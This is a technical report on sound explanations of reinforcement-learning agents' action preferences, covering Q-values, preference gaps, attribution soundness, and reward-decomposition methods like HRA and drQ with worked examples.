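# Sound explanations of a learned agent's action preferences

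## What an agent's action preference is

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error which actions earn it the most reward. Such agents play video games, steer robots and time traffic lights. Most now use neural networks, whose workings people cannot understand just by inspecting them, and a subfield called explainable reinforcement learning has developed to make their decisions understandable. Milani, Topin and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, trace interest in the subfield to the explainable-AI project of DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, reviews more than 250 papers and counts 90 methods that explain an agent's choice of a single action.

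Explaining a single action usually means explaining why the agent chose it over the alternatives, for example, why a lander fired its main engine instead of doing something else. For a large class of agents, this comparison is precise because the agent computes a score for every action and takes the one with the highest score.

### How an agent comes to score its actions

A robot vacuum cleaner is at the door of a dirty kitchen with its battery almost flat. Its *state* is what it observes at that moment (its position, the battery reading and the dirt on the floor). It can take one of two *actions*, cleaning the kitchen now or driving to the dock to charge first. After each action it receives a *reward*, a number that its designer chose: +4 for a clean kitchen, −10 if the battery dies and someone has to carry the robot home, and 0 otherwise. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action for every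 state.

Later rewards count for less. With a *discount factor* of 0.9, a reward one step away is worth 0.9 of its face value, a reward two steps away 0.81, and so on. Suppose a robot that cleans first has a one-in-five chance of running out of charge on the way home, while one that charges first always gets home. Cleaning first earns 4 immediately but has an expected loss of 2 one step later, so it is worth 4 + 0.9 × (0.2 × −10) = 2.2. Charging first earns nothing in the first step and 4 in the second, so it is worth 0.9 × 4 = 3.6.

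The numbers 2.2 and 3.6 are *action values*, or Q-values. van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, write the general definition as

Q_π(s,a) = E[R₁ + γR₂ + … | start in state s, take action a, then follow policy π]

where E stands for the average over chance, R₁ and R₂ for the successive rewards, and γ for the discount factor. The action a happens once, and everything after it follows the policy. This detail is easy to miss, and Bellemare, Ostrovski and colleagues (2015), in *Increasing the Action Gap*, built a small example around it. An agent can eat cake for a reward of 1, with a 50% chance of landing in a permanently bad state, or abstain for nothing. They chose the numbers so that abstaining is worth 0 under the best policy and eating is worth −ε, for some small positive ε. An agent that ate cake at every opportunity would do worse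 than that: its value is −ε/(1 − γ/2), nearly twice the loss when γ is close to 1. The score −ε belongs to an agent that eats once and then abstains for good. So the score of a rejected action describes one lapse followed by good behaviour.

A real robot has to learn its scores from experience, and Q̂ denotes the learned estimate. In *Q-learning*, the most familiar method, the agent moves its old estimate after each step towards a target, which is the reward it just received plus the discounted best score in the new state. If the robot's estimate for cleaning is 0 and its best score in the next state is −2, the target is 4 + 0.9 × (−2) = 2.2. With a learning rate of 0.1, the estimate moves a tenth of the way there, to 0.22. When there are too many states for a table, a neural network called a deep Q-network (DQN) takes the state as input and outputs one score per action. The *greedy policy*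 always takes the action with the highest learned score.

### Which action is higher, and by how much

An agent has an *action preference* for a over b in state s when Q̂(s,a) > Q̂(s,b). Lin, Lam and Fern (2020) use this definition for the preferences they want to explain in *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning via Embedded Self Predictions*. The term "preference" does not imply a wish or feeling. The *preference gap* is Q̂(s,a) − Q̂(s,b). If the vacuum cleaner has learned its two values correctly, its preference gap in favor of docking is 1.4. Bellemare and colleagues call this difference the action gap when a is the best action and b is the second best.

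The greedy policy depends only on the ordering of the scores. Doubling every reward changes the scores to 7.2 and 4.4 and the gap to 2.8, but the robot acts exactly as before. Adding 100 to both scores changes neither the ordering nor the gap, which is why van Hasselt and colleagues would not expect a uniform overestimate to make a policy any worse. Because the gap is in whatever units the designer chose for the reward, it is hard to interpret alone and means something mainly when compared with other gaps in the same agent.

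The gap between two actions' scores can be informative when compared with other gaps. Lin and colleagues trained an agent on Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft with three thrusters, and examined a moment when the craft was falling fast and rotating clockwise. The agent scored the main engine slightly above the right engine and far above both the left engine and doing nothing. The ordering alone shows only that the agent preferred the main engine to each alternative. The gaps show that its preferences over the left engine, which would speed up the rotation, and over doing nothing, which would leave the fall unchecked, are firm. The main and right engines are close to a tie, and Lin and colleagues call the reasons for that preference "more arbitrary".

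Near-ties may be very common. *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015) reports that for a trained agent on the Atari game Seaquest, the average gap between the best and second-best action was roughly 0.04, or around a quarter of one percent of the average state value of about 15. Small gaps are natural when decisions come fast. In the bicycle simulation that Bellemare and colleagues used, a step lasts a hundredth of a second, and each score assumes that the agent follows the greedy policy from the next step on, so one bad push lowers the score only slightly.

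A small error is then enough to reverse the ordering. In the cake example, an error of ε in the estimates can produce an agent that eats cake every time, which is the worst policy available. Anyone who explains a preference with a gap of 0.04 should at least consider whether it comes only from noise in the training.

### A wrong score still decides

Suppose the manufacturer trained the vacuum cleaner with a poor battery, stopped the learning, and shipped it with a better battery that never dies on the way back to the dock. The true value of cleaning has risen to 4, while docking is still worth 3.6. The robot goes on docking because its learned scores are still 2.2 for cleaning and 3.6 for docking. It prefers to dock because its score for cleaning includes a penalty of 1.8 for getting stranded, even though docking is now worse by 0.4. An explanation of the preference only has to say why the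 robot prefers docking, not whether docking is better.

Learned scores are often wrong. van Hasselt and colleagues trained DQN agents on Atari games and compared the scores with the discounted rewards that the finished agents actually collected. In the six games they show, the scores ended up consistently too high, in some cases vastly so. This happens because the learning rule uses the highest score in the next state, and the highest of several noisy estimates is likely to be an overestimate. If ten actions have exactly the same true value and the errors are spread evenly between −1 and 1, the highest estimate exceeds the true value by 9/11 on average, about 0.8. The agent then prefers some of these actions to others even though they are equally good.

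A learned score can be wrong by either of two standards. The first is the action's value under the best possible policy. The second is the action's true value under the agent's own greedy policy. *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) uses the second and defines overestimation as a score above that value. By this standard, an agent can be wrong about its own future behaviour and the results of that behaviour.

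Lin and colleagues found two mistaken preferences of this sort. In Cart Pole, where the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright, their agent correctly pushed left when the cart was close to the right edge of the track. When they mirrored the state, so that the cart was close to the left edge and moving towards it, the agent still preferred to push left. Its scores gave too much weight to the angle of the pole and too little to the boundary. The second mistake was in Tug of War, a strategy game that they built in StarCraft II. A large enemy force was attacking in the bottom lane, and the agent had enough money to stop it. It bought only one building there and lost, because its scores overestimated the damage it would do later in the top lane. There was no good argument for either action, so such an argument could not have explained the agent's preference. Explaining these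 preferences was useful because it revealed the flaws in the scores.

### Agents that hold probabilities

Some agents choose without consulting action values at all. *Policy Gradient Methods*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's standard textbook, describes agents that learn a number h(s,a) for each action and turn these numbers into probabilities with the soft-max formula:

π(a|s) = e^h(s,a) / Σ_b e^h(s,b)

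The chapter calls the h numbers "action preferences", which is unfortunate because they are not estimates of reward. When a single action is best, training keeps raising its h relative to the others, without limit if the network can represent arbitrarily large gaps. The gap between two actions' h values is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, so it measures how much more likely the agent is to choose one than the other, not how much reward is at stake. Only the gaps affect the probabilities. The lecture slides *Gradient-Bandit Algorithms* (2023) point out that adding 1000 to every preference leaves the probabilities unchanged.

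In some problems, such an agent has no clear favourite action and is right not to have one. The chapter's example is a short corridor whose squares all look the same to the agent, with the effects of "left" and "right" reversed in one of them. Every step costs 1. An agent that goes right 95% of the time does worse than −44, and one that goes left 95% of the time does worse than −82. The best policy goes right with a probability of about 0.59 and achieves about −11.6. There is then little reason to give for why the agent went right rather than left, since it goes left about two times in five.

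Many agents combine the two designs. In an *actor–critic* method, the actor holds the policy and the critic learns a value function used to train the actor. An explanation of the critic's values therefore describes something that shaped the policy during training but that the agent need not use when it acts.

### Three kinds of feature

An explanation breaks a preference down into features, and the literature uses this word for three quite different things.

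*Reward types* are named parts of the reward. The vacuum cleaner's reward has two types, cleaning and stranding. Docking first is slightly worse on cleaning (3.6 against 4) because the reward comes later, but better on stranding (0 against −1.8). These differences of −0.4 and +1.8 add up to its overall advantage of 1.4. Saulières reproduces an example from human–robot collaboration, with a chart comparing two robot speeds across four reward types.

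*Predicted outcomes* are things the agent expects to happen, whether or not the designer rewards them. For the vacuum cleaner, these could be the chance of ending up stranded or the number of minutes until the kitchen is clean. Lin and colleagues mention expected energy use, time spent in some region and future change in altitude. One of their Lunar Lander features is a safe landing.

*State features* are the values the agent observes now, such as the battery reading. When the state is an image, they are pixels or objects. Saulières shows a map of which parts of the image matter in the game Ms. Pac-Man, where the agent's choice to move right depends heavily on Ms. Pac-Man herself and on the pills along the right-hand path. State features get most of the attention. Saulières lists 54 works that measure their importance and only ten that explain an action by its rewards.

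The same word can name different kinds of features. As a state feature, "velocity" is the lander's current speed. In Lin and colleagues' explanations, "velocity" is a prediction of how much the speed will change from now on. A bar labelled "velocity" in a chart could show either, and the two support different conclusions about the agent.

### Why two scores and a good story are not enough

The simplest way to explain why the robot docked is to print its scores, 3.6 for docking and 2.2 for cleaning, but Lin and colleagues say this gives "little insight". Two robots can have the same scores for different reasons. Suppose a second robot vacuum never runs out of battery, but its designer subtracts 1.8 for vacuuming at night, and charging takes until morning. Cleaning now is worth 4 − 1.8 = 2.2 and docking first is worth 3.6, just as for the first robot. To make the robots clean sooner, an owner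 would have to change the battery in the first and the night-time penalty in the second, but the scores don't show which change each robot needs.

A bystander might say that the second robot docked because its battery was low. The battery may well have been low, but this explanation is false because battery risk plays no part in that robot's scores. Some explanation systems can make the same mistake. Milani and colleagues describe methods that learn from examples in which people have paired actions with reasons, and then generate similar reasons for the agent's actions. This training rewards reasons that sound right to people. Milani and colleagues warn against explanations that are "plausible but not valid", because they can raise trust in an agent without justifying it.

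Accurate facts about the future are not enough to explain a preference either. One approach runs the agent forward in a simulator after each of the two actions and reports what happens. For the robot with the improved battery, the simulation correctly shows that cleaning now gets the kitchen clean sooner and never strands the robot. This does not explain why the robot prefers docking, because that preference comes from a stranding penalty that remains only in the learned scores. Lin and colleagues likewise object that nothing ties simulated outcomes to the computation inside the agent. They call an explanation sound only if the contributions it assigns to its features add up exactly to the preference gap.

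## What makes an explanation sound

Lin and colleagues define an explanation of a preference for action a over action b as a pair of lists. The list D gives the difference between the two actions on each feature, and the list W gives each feature a weight. A feature's contribution is its difference times its weight, so their condition for a *sound* explanation becomes:

W·D = W₁D₁ + W₂D₂ + … + WₙDₙ = Q̂(s,a) − Q̂(s,b)

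The vacuum cleaner's differences on its two reward types, −0.4 for cleaning and 1.8 for stranding, form a sound explanation when both weights are 1. If a feature is measured in other units, its weight converts it into reward. For example, docking lowers the chance of getting stranded by 0.2, so the difference for that chance is −0.2. Its weight is −9, the penalty of −10 discounted by one step, so it again contributes 1.8.

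### A certificate for the preference

Lin and colleagues describe sound explanations as "certificates" for the agent's preferences. The sum equals the gap, which is positive exactly when the agent scores a above b and so prefers a. Anyone with the two lists can work out which action the agent prefers and by how much, and can check the explanation if they also have the two scores.

A weaker standard would require only that the sum have the right sign. This might seem enough for a greedy agent, which uses only the order of its scores. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) ask for the same kind of exact sum when explaining a neural network's output. They find it most clearly desirable when the number itself matters and not just the top label, as in a model that estimates insurance premiums.

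Checking the exact sum is still useful for a greedy agent because it reveals omissions. Suppose the true contributions are +4 and −1, and an explanation lists only the +4. The sign is right, but the sum is 4 and the gap is 3, so something is missing. An explanation that only has to get the sign right could also list contributions of +5 and −1 for a gap of 0.04, which would make a near-tie look like a firm preference.

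The definition divides up the gap between two scores because dividing up a single score does not work in general. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) proves this with a constant function. If the output is always 5, no feature affects it, so every feature should get a contribution of 0, but zeros cannot add up to 5. The paper concludes that contributions need a point of comparison, or *baseline*.

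The choice of baseline affects an explanation. *Sound Explanation for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Jia, Saowakon and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of the function x₁ − x₂ at the point (1, 0). The contributions of x₁ and x₂ are 2 and −1 relative to (−1, −1), but 0 and 1 relative to (1, 1), so the more important input changes. Jia and colleagues count this against attribution methods, since black, white and grey baselines are equally sensible for an image. The objection is weaker for action preferences, where the baseline is the rejected action and is given in the question. "Why the main engine and not the left one?" can have a different answer from "Why the main engine and not nothing?"

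### The whole truth and nothing but the truth

In formal logic, a system is sound if every statement it can derive is true, and complete if it can derive every true statement. In *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013) applied these terms to explanations. They define soundness ("nothing but the truth") as the extent to which each part of an explanation is truthful about the underlying system, and completeness ("the whole truth") as the extent to which the explanation describes all of the system. Explaining a complicated model with a simpler one reduces soundness, while describing only some of the real reasoning reduces completeness.

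The researchers tested soundness and completeness separately on 17 people with a music recommender that used 100 decision trees to predict whether a person would like a song. The most sound explanations showed a sample of the real trees. The least sound ones showed a single rule about one feature of the song, which the researchers had fitted to the recommender's predictions. They varied completeness by adding or removing other information, such as an overview of the whole process.

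People who got explanations high in both soundness and completeness had three of the four best scores for understanding the recommender. Explanations high in soundness but low in completeness produced some of the worst scores. The three lowest trust ratings came from people who got the one-feature rules along with otherwise complete information. One of them could not understand why the explanation kept going back to loudness. Each group had only four or five people, so these results are suggestive at best. People also hardly distinguished soundness from completeness. Their ratings of accuracy and coverage differed by only 1.5 points on average on a 21-point scale, so a reader's impression is a poor substitute for a formal check.

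Lin and colleagues' exact sum is closer to completeness than to soundness in this older sense. It guarantees that the contributions account for the whole gap, but not that each contribution is true. Sundararajan and colleagues call this exact-sum property "completeness". *The role of explainability in creating trustworthy artificial intelligence for health care* (2020), a survey of explainable AI in medicine, notes another name for it, "summation to delta". The survey itself uses "complete" in the older sense, and concludes that attribution methods are not complete because they explain only part of a model.

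"Sound" has stricter meanings too. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) argues that no attribution method much simpler than the network can be perfectly sound, because the true causes of an output are all the network's weights and calculations. Other researchers measure faithfulness by removing the features that an explanation marks as important and seeing how much the agent's performance drops. *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls this practice common. Lin and colleagues' definition is much narrower than either, but anyone can check with arithmetic whether an explanation meets it.

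### Three explanations with the same sum

Suppose the vacuum cleaner prefers plan a to plan b by 3 points. With plan a, it expects to clean two more rooms and finish with one unit less of battery charge, so D = (2, −1). Each of these explanations is sound:

| Weights | Contributions | Implied reason for the preference |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | +4 and −1 | The two extra rooms are worth the loss of charge. |
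| (1, −1) | +2 and +1 | The extra rooms are good, and so is a lower battery. |
| (0, −3) | 0 and +3 | Only the lower battery counts, and the rooms are irrelevant. |

An owner would find nothing wrong with the robot in the top row, but the bottom row suggests a serious mistake in its training. Both rows fit the sum, as does any weight w for the rooms if the weight for the charge is 2w − 3. In general, one equation fixes only one weight, so if n features differ between the actions, the other n − 1 weights can have any values. One agent that Lin and colleagues trained had 131 features.

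The definition rules out any set of features on which two actions match exactly but have different scores. No weights can produce that gap, which shows that the agent is using something the features leave out. But a single feature equal to the total future reward, with a weight of 1, always satisfies the definition, and Lin and colleagues point out that this choice would do nothing for explainability.

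Using the same weights for every comparison removes much of the freedom in choosing them. Suppose the robot also prefers plan c to plan d by 3 points, with D = (1, 1). Of all the weights that fit the first comparison, only (2, 1) also fits this one. If an agent's score is a weighted sum of features, its own weights are the same everywhere and give a sound explanation of any preference. In a non-linear agent, the effect of one feature can depend on the others, so the weights may have to change from one comparison to the next. *Integrated gradients* is one of several reasonable ways to choose them. Sundararajan and colleagues give a case where two exact methods disagree about which inputs matter.

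Even contributions that come from the agent's real scoring function can mislead. Suppose a lander's score depends only on its predicted speed and is 0 at speed 0, 4 at speed 1 and 3 at speed 2. An action that leads to speed 2 scores 3 points more than one that leads to speed 0, so speed gets the whole contribution of +3. Slowing from speed 2 to speed 1 would raise the score, but a reader could easily take the +3 to mean that going even faster would raise it.

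*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a limit on attribution methods whose contributions add up exactly and which treat a feature on its own when the model does not combine it with others. For models as flexible as most neural networks, someone who sees only these attributions cannot be sure of doing better than random guessing about whether raising a feature would raise the output. The result does not apply to linear models. A sound explanation of a non-linear preference accounts for the difference between two particular actions, and an engineer who wants to know the effect of a slightly different value should run the model on that value.

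### Four conditions for trusting an explanation

A trustworthy explanation has to meet other conditions besides the matching sum. The grouping into four below is this report's own, but the individual requirements come from the literature.

1. **The contributions add up to the preference gap.** *xSRL* (2024), a method for explaining agents with safety concerns, estimates the agent's values for risk and for its task and reports the typical error. If that error is larger than the gap, the estimates can favour the wrong action.
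2. **The weights come from the agent's own computation.** The one-feature rules in the music study fail here because they came from a separate model that only imitated the recommender's predictions.
3. **The predicted features are accurate and mean what their names say.** If someone swaps the labels "landing" and "fuel" on a chart of contributions, the sum stays the same but the explanation becomes false.
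4. **The agent acts on these values.** Many agents explore during training with an *ε-greedy* policy. As *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it, the agent takes its highest-scoring action with probability 1 − ε and otherwise a random worse one. The scores do not explain why it took the random action.

Jia and colleagues define a sound explanation by drawing a system as a network of calculation steps and cutting it somewhere between the inputs and the output. The explanation is all the values that cross the cut. In their example of a cancer predictor, one model turns a patient's records into a few concepts, such as abdominal pain, and a second model calculates the risk from those concepts. The concepts are a sound explanation because the second model uses nothing else. By this definition, if an agent calculates its scores only from a list of predicted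 outcomes, that list is already a sound explanation, even before anyone calculates weights.

*TalkToAgent* (2025) uses a language model to identify the meaningful parts of an agent's reward function and rewrite the code to return each part separately. This can produce a sensible breakdown of the reward, but an agent that learned only from the total may not have calculated those parts when it chose its action.

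Jia and colleagues acknowledge that their sound explanations can still be wrong about the world. If the first model's output includes abdominal pain that the patient never had, and the second model uses that value, the explanation correctly describes the calculation, but a doctor would draw the wrong conclusion from it. Lin and colleagues similarly want accurate predictions because people will interpret them.

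The accuracy condition needs care because an explanation should sometimes reveal an agent's mistakes. If an explanation shows that the vacuum cleaner with the improved battery still predicts a one-in-five chance of getting stranded, its owner can compare that prediction with the true chance and find the problem. It would be worse if the number labelled "chance of getting stranded" had never tracked stranding at all. The sum could still be exact, but the owner could not learn from the label what the robot predicts. Checking the predictions against what happens is how to tell how far to trust the label.

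### What the order of the scores leaves open

Many different sets of scores lead a greedy agent to the same choice, but they do not all have the same sound explanations.

A sound explanation of an agent's preferences does not have to account for a constant added to the score of every action in a state. *Spectral Analysis of Dueling Q-Learning* (2026) shows that any set of scores splits in exactly one way into a part common to all actions and a part that differs between them. Adding a constant changes only the common part. The vacuum cleaner's scores of 3.6 and 2.2, for example, have a common part of 2.9 and differences of +0.7 and −0.7.

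Some agents have separate network outputs for the state's value and for each action's advantage. Without a further rule, the value could go up by 100 and every advantage down by 100 with no effect on the action scores. *An Analysis of Action-Value Temporal-Difference Methods That Learn State Values* (2025) explains that the usual formula subtracts the average advantage to make the split unique. Anyone who interprets those outputs separately should also subtract the average from each advantage.

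Multiplying every score by a positive number multiplies the contributions and the gap by the same number, so their proportions stay the same. If the robot's scores double, contributions of +4 and −1 become +8 and −2, and the rooms still count four times as much as the charge.

Other increasing transformations keep the order of the scores but can also change the relative sizes of the gaps between them. Suppose three actions have scores of 9, 4 and 0. The gap between the top two is 5, and the gap between the bottom two is 4. Taking the square root of each score gives 3, 2 and 0. The agent makes the same choice, but the larger gap is now between the bottom two.

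The contributions within a single comparison can change in the same way. Suppose we move gradually from the features of the action scored 0 to those of the action scored 9. At first only feature one affects the score, raising it from 0 to 4. After that only feature two does, raising it from 4 to 9. Integrated gradients credits each rise to the feature that caused it, so the contributions are 4 and 5. If we take the square roots of the scores, the score rises from 0 to 2 and then from 2 to 3, so the contributions are 2 and 1. Feature two is more important than feature one under the original scores but less important under their square roots, although both explanations are sound for their own scores and both agents choose the same action.

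This is a practical problem because some agents do learn transformed scores. *Observe and Look Further* (2018) introduced a function h that shrinks action values to make training more stable, and *Agent57* (2020), which describes an agent for Atari games, uses a function of the same kind. *Pre-training with Non-expert Human Demonstration for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) gives the formula

h(z) = sign(z)(√(|z| + 1) − 1) + εz

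where ε is a small constant. Ignoring the last term, a score of 15 becomes 3, one of 8 becomes 2, and one of 3 becomes 1. Gaps of 7 and 5 both shrink to 1. Anyone explaining such an agent has to decide whether to divide up the gap between the transformed scores or to convert them back into reward first, and should state which.

The transformation is sure to preserve the order only if it is applied to the finished scores. *Observe and Look Further* gives the example of a bowling game with a single throw. If training caps every reward at 1, a throw that hits one pin is as good as one that hits all ten. The order can also change when outcomes are uncertain. An even chance of 0 or 9 averages 4.5, which beats a guaranteed 4. If we take square roots before averaging, the gamble averages 1.5 and the guaranteed 4 becomes 2, so the gamble loses. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability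 in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) cites the classic result that only multiplying by a positive number and adding a constant preserves all preferences between gambles.

The learning rule also affects the gaps. Bellemare and colleagues designed a rule that calculates an action's value as if the agent will repeat that action whenever it returns to the same state. In their cake example, this widens the gap between abstaining and eating from ε to ε/(1 − γ/2), and abstaining is still the best action. Two agents can therefore learn the same task and behave identically but need explanations with different sums.

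For some agents, the size of the gap does affect behaviour. A *Boltzmann-rational* agent applies the soft-max formula to its action values, so the odds between two actions depend on the gap. With the vacuum cleaner's gap of 1.4 and the simplest setting of the formula, it would dock about four times as often as it cleaned. If every reward doubled, it would dock about 16 times as often. Skalse and colleagues point out that an observer can infer the size of the differences from noisy choices of this kind, but only an order from noiseless comparisons. Someone who watches a greedy agent can see that it prefers docking, but needs access to the scores to check whether the contributions in an explanation add up to the right number.

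## Splitting the reward into types

An engineer does not have to choose weights for an explanation if the agent's score is already a sum of parts in the same unit. Designers write many rewards this way. The reward for the battle game Dota 2, for example, adds up more than ten quantities, such as kills, deaths and net worth. An ordinary agent receives only the total. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition* (Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, 2019) gives the agent each part separately and trains it to predict each one. In a racing game, these predictions could show whether a car swerved to get closer to the goal or to avoid a crash.

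Researchers split rewards to speed up learning before they used the method to explain an agent's choices. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019), a user study of charts based on this method, traces its use for explanation to Erwig and colleagues in 2018.

### Why the parts add up

If R_c(s,a) is the reward of type c, the full reward is the sum of R_c(s,a) over all types. The average of a sum equals the sum of the averages, so the action values of any one policy π split in the same way:

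Q_π(s,a) = Σ_c Q_π,c(s,a)

Here Q_π,c(s,a) is the discounted future reward of type c after taking action a and then following π. The advantage of action a over action b on type c is the difference between two learned estimates:

Δ_c = Q̂_c(s,a) − Q̂_c(s,b)

Juozapaitis and colleagues call the full list of these differences a *reward difference explanation* (RDX) and draw it as a bar chart with one bar for each type. The bars add up to the preference gap, so an RDX is a sound explanation with every weight equal to 1. (For agents with many reward types, they also propose a shortened version, the minimal sufficient explanation.)

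Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) give an example from the Atari game Gopher in *Causal State Distillation for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*. Their agent preferred moving left without firing to moving left while firing. The difference was +0.396 on the reward type for the gopher and −0.047 on the type for the ground, which add up to 0.349. The gopher difference is larger than the total because the ground difference slightly favors firing.

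*Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* (2024) splits the same action value by time step instead of by reward type, which shows when the agent expects reward.

The equation for Q_π requires that all the parts are based on the same future policy. Whether the learned parts meet this condition depends on the learning rule.

### Whose future each part describes

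Juozapaitis and colleagues compare three rules. All of them keep a separate estimate for each reward type. When action a in state s brings a reward r_c and leads to state s′, the estimate Q̂_c(s,a) moves towards

r_c + γ Q̂_c(s′,a′)

The rules differ only in the next action a′.

*HRA* (hybrid reward architecture) uses the action with the highest estimate for type c alone. Each estimate therefore describes the future of an imaginary agent that receives only that type of reward. In *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning* (2017), van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues designed this rule to speed up learning, since one reward type often depends on only a few features of the state. In one test, an agent collects five fruits on a grid with ten possible fruit locations. They gave each location its own reward type, and HRA clearly outperformed a DQN with the same network. On Ms. Pac-Man,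 HRA scored above human level. They accepted that choosing actions by the summed estimates would generally not give the best policy.

*drSARSA* uses the action the agent actually takes next, including any random action it takes to explore, so its estimates describe an agent that keeps exploring. Engineers usually switch exploration off once training ends, so the estimates don't match how the finished agent behaves. Reducing exploration during training doesn't fully solve this, because an explanation also needs accurate values for the rejected actions, and the agent has to try those actions to learn their values.

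*drQ* (decomposed reward Q-learning) uses the action with the highest total value over all reward types, so every estimate predicts future reward under the agent's own greedy policy.

van Seijen and colleagues also tried a version of HRA in which every part describes an agent that moves at random, and it gave their best results on the fruit task. Its parts do share one policy, so they add up to that policy's true value. But the finished agent picks the highest total and does not move at random. A chart of these parts would show how much fruit of each kind a random walk would collect.

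### Treasure, gold and standing still

Suppose an agent can go up, go left or stay where it is. Going up ends the episode with a treasure worth 15, going left ends it with gold worth 10, and staying earns nothing and leaves the agent in the same state. The discount factor is 0.99. The best choice is to go up at once.

All three rules learn that going up is worth 15 in treasure and going left is worth 10 in gold, but they learn different values for staying. The drSARSA values in the table are for an agent that goes up 90% of the time and takes each of the other actions 5% of the time.

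| Rule | Treasure from staying | Gold from staying | Total for staying | Greedy choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRA | 14.85 | 9.90 | 24.75 | Stay |
| drSARSA | 14.06 | 0.52 | 14.58 | Up |
| drQ | 14.85 | 0 | 14.85 | Up |

HRA's treasure estimate assumes the agent will go up on the next step, which gives 0.99 × 15 = 14.85. Its gold estimate assumes the agent will go left on the next step, which gives 0.99 × 10 = 9.9. The agent cannot do both, because either action ends the episode. But HRA adds the two estimates, and the sum of 24.75 is higher than the 15 for going up, so the agent stays. It faces the same scores on every step, so it stays forever and earns nothing.

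An RDX for this agent shows why it prefers staying to going up. Staying is worse by 0.15 on treasure and better by 9.9 on gold, for a total of 9.75, which is exactly the gap between 24.75 and 15. The explanation is sound and its arithmetic is correct, but it gives a false description of the agent's future. The agent's actual policy is to stay for ever, so staying brings no treasure and no gold, and going up would be better by 15.

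This explanation can still be useful because it correctly shows that the preference comes from the gold estimate, which is a strong clue to the fault in the learning rule. But the 9.9 is the gold an agent could get if gold were its only reward, and unless it is labelled that way, most readers would assume it is the gold this agent will get.

The drSARSA agent goes up, but its explanation has a milder version of the same problem. It gives staying 0.52 in gold, which the agent would collect only by going left at random, and the finished agent never does that. With drQ, the advantage of going up over staying is 0.15 in treasure and zero in gold, which is exactly the reward lost by wasting one step.

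*Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning* (Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues, 2017) analyses the general case. HRA adds up the best future for each type, and this sum is never lower than the best total from a single future. The two are equal only if the same actions are best for every type. Otherwise HRA overestimates the total, which can create an *attractor*, a state that the agent prefers not to leave. In an example with the same structure as this one, the paper shows that the agent stays whenever the discount factor is greater than the larger reward's share of the sum of the two rewards. Here that share is 15/25, or 0.6. The effect also appeared in Pac-Boy, a maze game with fruits and ghosts. With a discount factor of 0.9, the agent went straight to the middle of the maze and did not move until a ghost came too close, but it played almost perfectly when the factor was 0.4.

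A lower discount factor can correct the agent's choice without correcting its explanation. With a discount factor of 0.5, HRA's score for staying is 7.5 + 5 = 12.5, so the agent goes up, which is correct. Its explanation is +7.5 for treasure and −5 for gold. A reader would conclude that going up sacrifices some gold, but an agent that stayed for one step would then go up anyway and never get the gold. The correct contributions are +7.5 for treasure and 0 for gold.

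Good performance is therefore weak evidence that the bars are right. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) explains agents that learned with HRA and reports that, in a highway driving environment, HRA learned about as well as an agent without split rewards. This result cannot show whether the part for each reward type describes what the agent will do.

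### What drQ guarantees

drQ adapts an earlier rule for teams of cooperating agents. Laroche and colleagues described the same idea under the name *empathic planning*, and showed that its totals lead to the best policy if every part has access to the full state. For explanation, the totals are not enough. In the HRA example with a discount factor of 0.5, the agent makes the best choice with the wrong parts.

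Juozapaitis and colleagues proved that drQ's estimate for each reward type c, Q̂_c(s,a), also converges with probability 1 to that type's value under the optimal policy. Their theorem covers agents that store every estimate in a table. It requires the usual conditions for Q-learning: the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often, and its learning rates have an infinite sum but a finite sum of squares.

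The usual convergence proof for Q-learning does not extend to the parts. It relies on the average update being a *contraction*, which means that applying it to any two sets of estimates leaves them at most γ times as far apart as before. Repeated updates therefore pull all estimates towards a single point.

A near-tie shows why this fails for drQ's parts. Suppose the gold is worth 14.99 instead of 10. An error of 0.02 can then make going left look better than going up. Without the error, drQ moves the estimates for staying towards 14.85 in treasure and 0 in gold. With it, drQ moves them towards 0 in treasure and 14.84 in gold. The total barely changes, but each part changes by more than 14, so two almost identical sets of estimates can have very different updates.

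Juozapaitis and colleagues solved this by showing that a contraction exists after a finite number of updates and that it leads to the correct parts. Intuitively, once the totals are accurate enough, the greedy action in each state stops changing, and from then on drQ only measures the value of one fixed policy.

With an exact tie, there may be no single correct explanation to converge to. If the treasure and the gold are both worth 15, going up and going left are equally good. Staying is worth 14.85 either way, but that value can be all treasure or all gold, depending on which the agent would take next. The theorem refers to *the* optimal policy, and its conclusion makes most sense when there is only one. Since near-ties are common in agents such as the Seaquest player, an engineer could train the same agent several times and check whether the bars stay similar.

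The guarantee does not extend to neural networks. For these, Juozapaitis and colleagues use drDQN, a version of DQN that has a set of outputs for each reward type and chooses the next action by the highest total. They rely on experiments to show that it works. One of the main ways to make learning faster is to give each part of the agent only its own piece of the state. Laroche and colleagues point out that the whole agent's next action cannot be determined from that piece alone, so it has to be estimated.

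### Comparing the parts with exact values

Juozapaitis and colleagues tested the parts directly in CliffWorld, a grid small enough to solve exactly. It contains cliffs, a monster, gold bars and two treasures, worth 1 and 15. Reaching a cliff, the monster or a treasure ends the episode, while collecting gold does not. The best route goes around the cliffs to the larger treasure.

At successive points in training, they used the known rules of the grid to calculate the exact value of each reward type under the agent's current greedy policy. They then measured the average difference between the learned and exact values. This is a much stronger check than checking the sum, which HRA passes by construction. It also works even when the policy is poor, since the exact values describe whatever the agent does at that point.

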